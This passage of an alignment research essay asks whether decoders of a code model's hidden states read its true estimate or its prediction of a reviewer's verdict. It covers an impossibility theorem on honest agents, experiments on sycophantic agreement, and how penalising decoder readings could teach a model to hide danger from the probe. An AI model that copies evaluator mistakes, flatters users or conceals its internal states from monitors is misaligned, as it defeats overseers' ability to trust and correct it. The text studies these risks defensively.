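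"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives several examples of a mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones. A model might track atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast social change from principles that never mention individuals' wishes. The report's main concern is messier cases, in which a model's internal quantities are neither more detailed nor more general than human concepts and may have no short explanation. It leaves open how much this matters, stating that ontology identification could be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

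Even on checkable questions, models sometimes represent something slightly different from what researchers expected. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and some orbit networks seem to follow an ellipse instead of calculating a force. Researchers found these mismatches by trying different labels until a probe worked, which they could do only because a program could produce the labels. A code model might represent "changes like this one usually get reversed", which helps it predict the text of software projects but applies to changes that slow down pages as well as changes that lose data. If deletion is the only serious fault in the test copies, a decoder could read this quantity and score perfectly. It could then be wrong on open-world cases, where nobody could produce new labels to discover the error.

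Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard addresses this premise. They propose that a representation is belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, so that one decoding method works for city locations, the sizes of numbers and the qualities of job applicants. A model that stored truth along one direction but reversed the sign for some subjects would fail this standard. If a model met it, researchers could read the model's beliefs on subjects where they have no labels.

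Uniformity is a matter of degree and depends on the methods available. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence from Marks and Tegmark that the truth of more complex sentences becomes readable in later layers. If researchers had a reliable rule for choosing the layer, a decoder that followed it could still be uniform. Such a rule would matter for the database change, whose outcome depends on several intermediate conclusions. Herrmann and Levinstein also acknowledge weak evidence against uniformity, since Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities. The later experiments showed good transfer between some subjects but poor transfer to longer sums.

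Even uniform results come only from subjects with labels, so applying them to open-world questions is still an extrapolation. We have a fairly good reason to make it, because a better simulator can make a question checkable without changing the model's hidden states. If the model represents checkable and open-world questions differently, the cause must be something that tends to accompany checkability. Open-world questions may be more complex, for example, or training may have rewarded correct answers only where a check existed. Researchers can vary complexity within a checkable domain and see whether the decoder fails. The effect of rewards needs separate treatment.

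Researchers can also run the coherence and use tests on the engineers' actual question, since neither test requires knowing the right answer. If the readings are coherent, the probabilities of "this change will lose data" and "this change will not lose data" should add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the number of stars in the Milky Way, which is either even or odd, although nobody knows which. Rewording a claim should not change its probability, and "it will lose data and the backups will fail" should never be more probable than "it will lose data". Incoherent readings would be a strong reason to distrust the decoder. Coherent readings are weaker evidence in its favor, because the decoder could be reading one of many other properties that are also coherent, such as what most people in the West believe.

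The use requirement is that a representation affects the model's output in the way a belief should. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model chooses between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should stop choosing the umbrella. The engineers could similarly push the reading for data loss from "true" to "false" and check whether the model becomes more willing to recommend the change. But a model that aims for approval would also respond to its prediction of what a reviewer will conclude. Herrmann and Levinstein note that it is hard to predict how beliefs should affect an output without knowing the model's aims, because true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models.

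### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The last premise is that training does not make the output differ where no check exists. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on a system's answers can't guarantee this. In one example, which is close to the engineers' problem, a developer trains an agent to predict whether code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as labels, and then applies it to code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

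They draw the situation as a diagram of variables, such as the true state Y, the evaluator's verdict E and the agent's answer D, with arrows showing which variables influence which. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess about Y and 0 otherwise. An honest answer is the value of Y that the agent itself considers most probable. An evaluation simulator instead answers with the evaluator's best guess, as the human simulator does. An agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward in all of them.

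The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. It also assumes that the training method is "indifferent" between robustly capable agents: for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals:

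- U: give the answer that is most probably true.
- Ũ: give the answer that matches E.

During training, E always matches the most probable value, so the same behaviour is best for both goals. An agent that pursues Ũ is therefore robustly capable under the training conditions, and an indifferent method may produce it. In at least one case outside those conditions, the evaluator is wrong and the agent gives the same wrong answer.

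A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If an agent can learn to predict the mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than answering honestly. This holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the circumstances but does not change them. Unpredictable random mistakes do not have this effect.

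The main theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator but gives no probability that it will. The proof relies heavily on the assumption of indifference, which is that training might produce any capable agent. Given that assumption, the proof only has to show that the evaluation simulator is a capable agent. The theorem would not apply to a training method with a known tendency to produce honest agents. It also might not apply to a method whose feedback depends on the agent's internal computation, and Friedl and colleagues suggest studying interpretability methods for this purpose.

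They also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the problem of ontology identification. They define honesty as giving the single most probable answer, so an agent that puts the chance of data loss at 30% counts as honest when it answers "no loss", even though the engineers would want to know about that risk.

The theorem is about agents, but the same ambiguity arises for a probe. Weights that decode the model's estimate may match the labels no better than weights that decode the expected verdict. Access to hidden states does not remove the ambiguity, since the reporters in the vault have it too. To choose between decoders, researchers need evidence beyond agreement with the labels, such as how the decoders respond to interventions or to pairs of nearly identical programs.

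The problem does not arise in Othello, because the program is right about every board, so a decoder that imitates it is also right. In a partially simulable domain, the checker is right about `n` but cannot reliably predict what will happen to customers.

### Training with several grades of checker

One response is to tell the model during training how good each piece of feedback is. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* by attaching a description of the evaluator to every training example. When they use the model, they describe a stricter evaluator than any in training, hoping the model will extend the pattern. Eliciting latent knowledge is one of their motivations, but their two experiments tested written answers, not decoders.

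In the arithmetic experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether it was right. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. A label indicated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time the label was 0%, representing a strict evaluator outside the training range. The model trained with labels wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels. Their accuracies were 73.8%, 51.5% and 48.4%, respectively.

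Six of the nine runs behind these averages learned to follow the label, and three remained sycophantic. The extrapolation was also short, because the reward already favoured correcting the user whenever s was below 1. The model had to continue a pattern it had partly seen, on sums that should be easy for a model of this size.

The other experiment required a longer extrapolation. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on articles written from four political positions, each labelled with its position, and then asked it for unbiased ones. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for models trained without labels or with shuffled ones. It had scored 82.0% before this training, so labelling offset only part of the decline caused by the biased articles. The judge was an AI model closely related to the one that wrote the training articles, which may have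 affected the scores.

Simulators could provide a better test of this idea. Researchers could label code with the verdicts of three checkers: an unaided engineer, an engineer with a test copy, and an engineer with a simulator of staggered updates. They would train the model on the verdicts of the two weaker checkers, ask it for the strongest checker's verdicts, and compare its answers with the simulator's output. Success would show that the model can go beyond the checkers in its training, but not that asking for the verdict of "a checker who knows everything" produces the model's own estimate, because the model might answer as it expects an expert with slightly better tools to answer.

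### Training against interpreters and tests

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning. The model writes a program, an interpreter runs it against tests, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that pass. Beliefs in checkable domains may be unrepresentative of open-world beliefs because the checks helped to shape the model.

Training could make the decoder work better on code than elsewhere. A model has to work out what a program does to pass tests, so rewarding it for passing them may improve its representation of program state. No similar reward exists for predicting whether customers will need a file next year. In the robot finger experiments, a probe's ability to read an object's stiffness depended mainly on whether training had required the model to predict touch. If the same holds for language models, the decoder may have much less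 to read on an open-world question.

The other effect is that the decoder may read the test result the model expects instead of whether the model believes the program works. Rewarding a model for passing tests can encourage it to represent these two things separately. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 programs either work and pass or are broken and fail. Another 60 work but fail because the tests are too specific, and 40 are broken but pass because the tests are incomplete. A decoder that reads whether the program works matches 90% of the test results, while one that reads the expected test result could match all of them. If recognisable patterns cause the disagreements, they are learnable mistakes in Friedl and colleagues' sense, and fitting a decoder to the test results favours the second decoder. A live database has no test result to predict, so that decoder's output there would have no clear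 meaning.

Only experiments can show how large these effects are. When Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an Olmo model through training that rewarded working code, an earlier probe became less accurate. The model's representation had changed, but not necessarily towards the tests' verdict. To find out whether it had, researchers could compare versions of one model from before and after such training, using programs on which the tests and independent engineers disagree. If only the later version's readings matched the tests rather than the engineers, code would be a poor guide to open-world questions for that model, and physics and chemistry problems without automatic rewards would be better test domains.

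Developers could also make the decoder less reliable by using it in training. If they penalised a model whenever the decoder output "data loss", training could lead the model to write safer code, or it could change the model's hidden states so that the decoder no longer detected the danger. Either change would reduce the penalty, so fewer "data loss" readings after such training would be weak evidence of safety.

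### How much a passed test should change our minds

How much a test supports a faithful decoder depends on how likely other decoders are to pass it. Suppose there are only two possibilities, with even odds: the decoder reads the model's estimate, or it uses a shortcut. The numbers here are invented. The test uses new programs from the same generator as the training programs. A faithful decoder would pass with probability 0.95 and a shortcut with probability 0.90. After a pass, the probability that the decoder is faithful is

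0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The decoder has done well, but we have learned almost nothing. Now researchers change the programs so that the surface cues point to the wrong answers. A faithful decoder would pass this independent test with probability 0.90 and a shortcut with probability 0.20. After both passes, the probability is

(0.95 × 0.90) / (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83.

"Independent" means that passing on the original programs does not make a shortcut more likely to pass on the changed ones. If both sets of programs shared another cue, a shortcut that had passed once might pass again with probability 0.85, and the result would be 0.53 instead of 0.83.

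A third possibility is that the decoder reads the model's prediction of what a checker would conclude. On checkable questions, such a decoder passes both tests exactly as often as a faithful one. If all three possibilities start with a probability of one third, passing both tests raises the faithful decoder and the checker-reading decoder to 0.45 each and lowers the shortcut to 0.10. More tests of this kind can eliminate the shortcut, but they cannot raise the probability of a faithful decoder above one half. That would require a test on which the faithful decoder and the checker-reading decoder behave differently.

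A failure often changes the probabilities more than a success. If the decoder had passed on the original programs and then failed on those with misleading cues, the probability that it was faithful would have fallen from 0.51 to 0.12, because a faithful decoder should rarely fail. A pass changes the probability little when we already expect it. The premises are also general claims, so one clear counterexample can refute a premise even though many successes cannot prove it.

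This depends on a faithful decoder rarely failing the test. If the model often can't solve the altered programs, a faithful decoder might pass only 60% of the time. A failure would reduce the probability from 0.51 to 0.35, while a pass would raise it to 0.76. Researchers can make a failure more informative by first checking that the model answers the questions correctly, and by trying other layers and tokens on separate data.

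### Writing down what a test supports

A team that has tested a decoder should state which premises its results support and which it has left untested. Such a statement might read as follows, again with invented numbers:

> The decoder reads layer 18 of version 3 of the model, just before the answer. On 2,000 new programs that the model answered correctly, it matched the interpreter 96% of the time, compared with 70% for the same kind of decoder on an untrained network and 88% for a decoder fitted to the model's output scores. With misleading variable names, its accuracy was 93%. Editing the hidden state changed the model's answer as predicted in 71% of cases, compared with 6% for random edits. The decoder was also 84% accurate on claims about thrown objects, which the team had not used to fit it or to choose the layer and threshold. These results support using the decoder to read this model's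 estimates about short programs like those in the test and, less strongly, about other claims that a simulator can settle. For claims about customers' data, the team has no error rate and can't tell the model's estimate from its prediction of what a reviewer with a test copy would conclude. A reading of "this will lose data" is a reason to review the change, but a reading of "this will not lose data" doesn't justify skipping a review. The team must repeat the tests after any further training of the model.

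The statement treats the two readings differently partly because an unnecessary review does less harm than losing data. Another reason comes from the two reporters. If the decoder imitates a reviewer, its dangerous errors occur when the reviewer would miss the problem, so they appear as reassuring readings. An alarming reading means that the model expects either data loss or an objection from a competent reviewer, and the engineers would want to look at the change in both cases.
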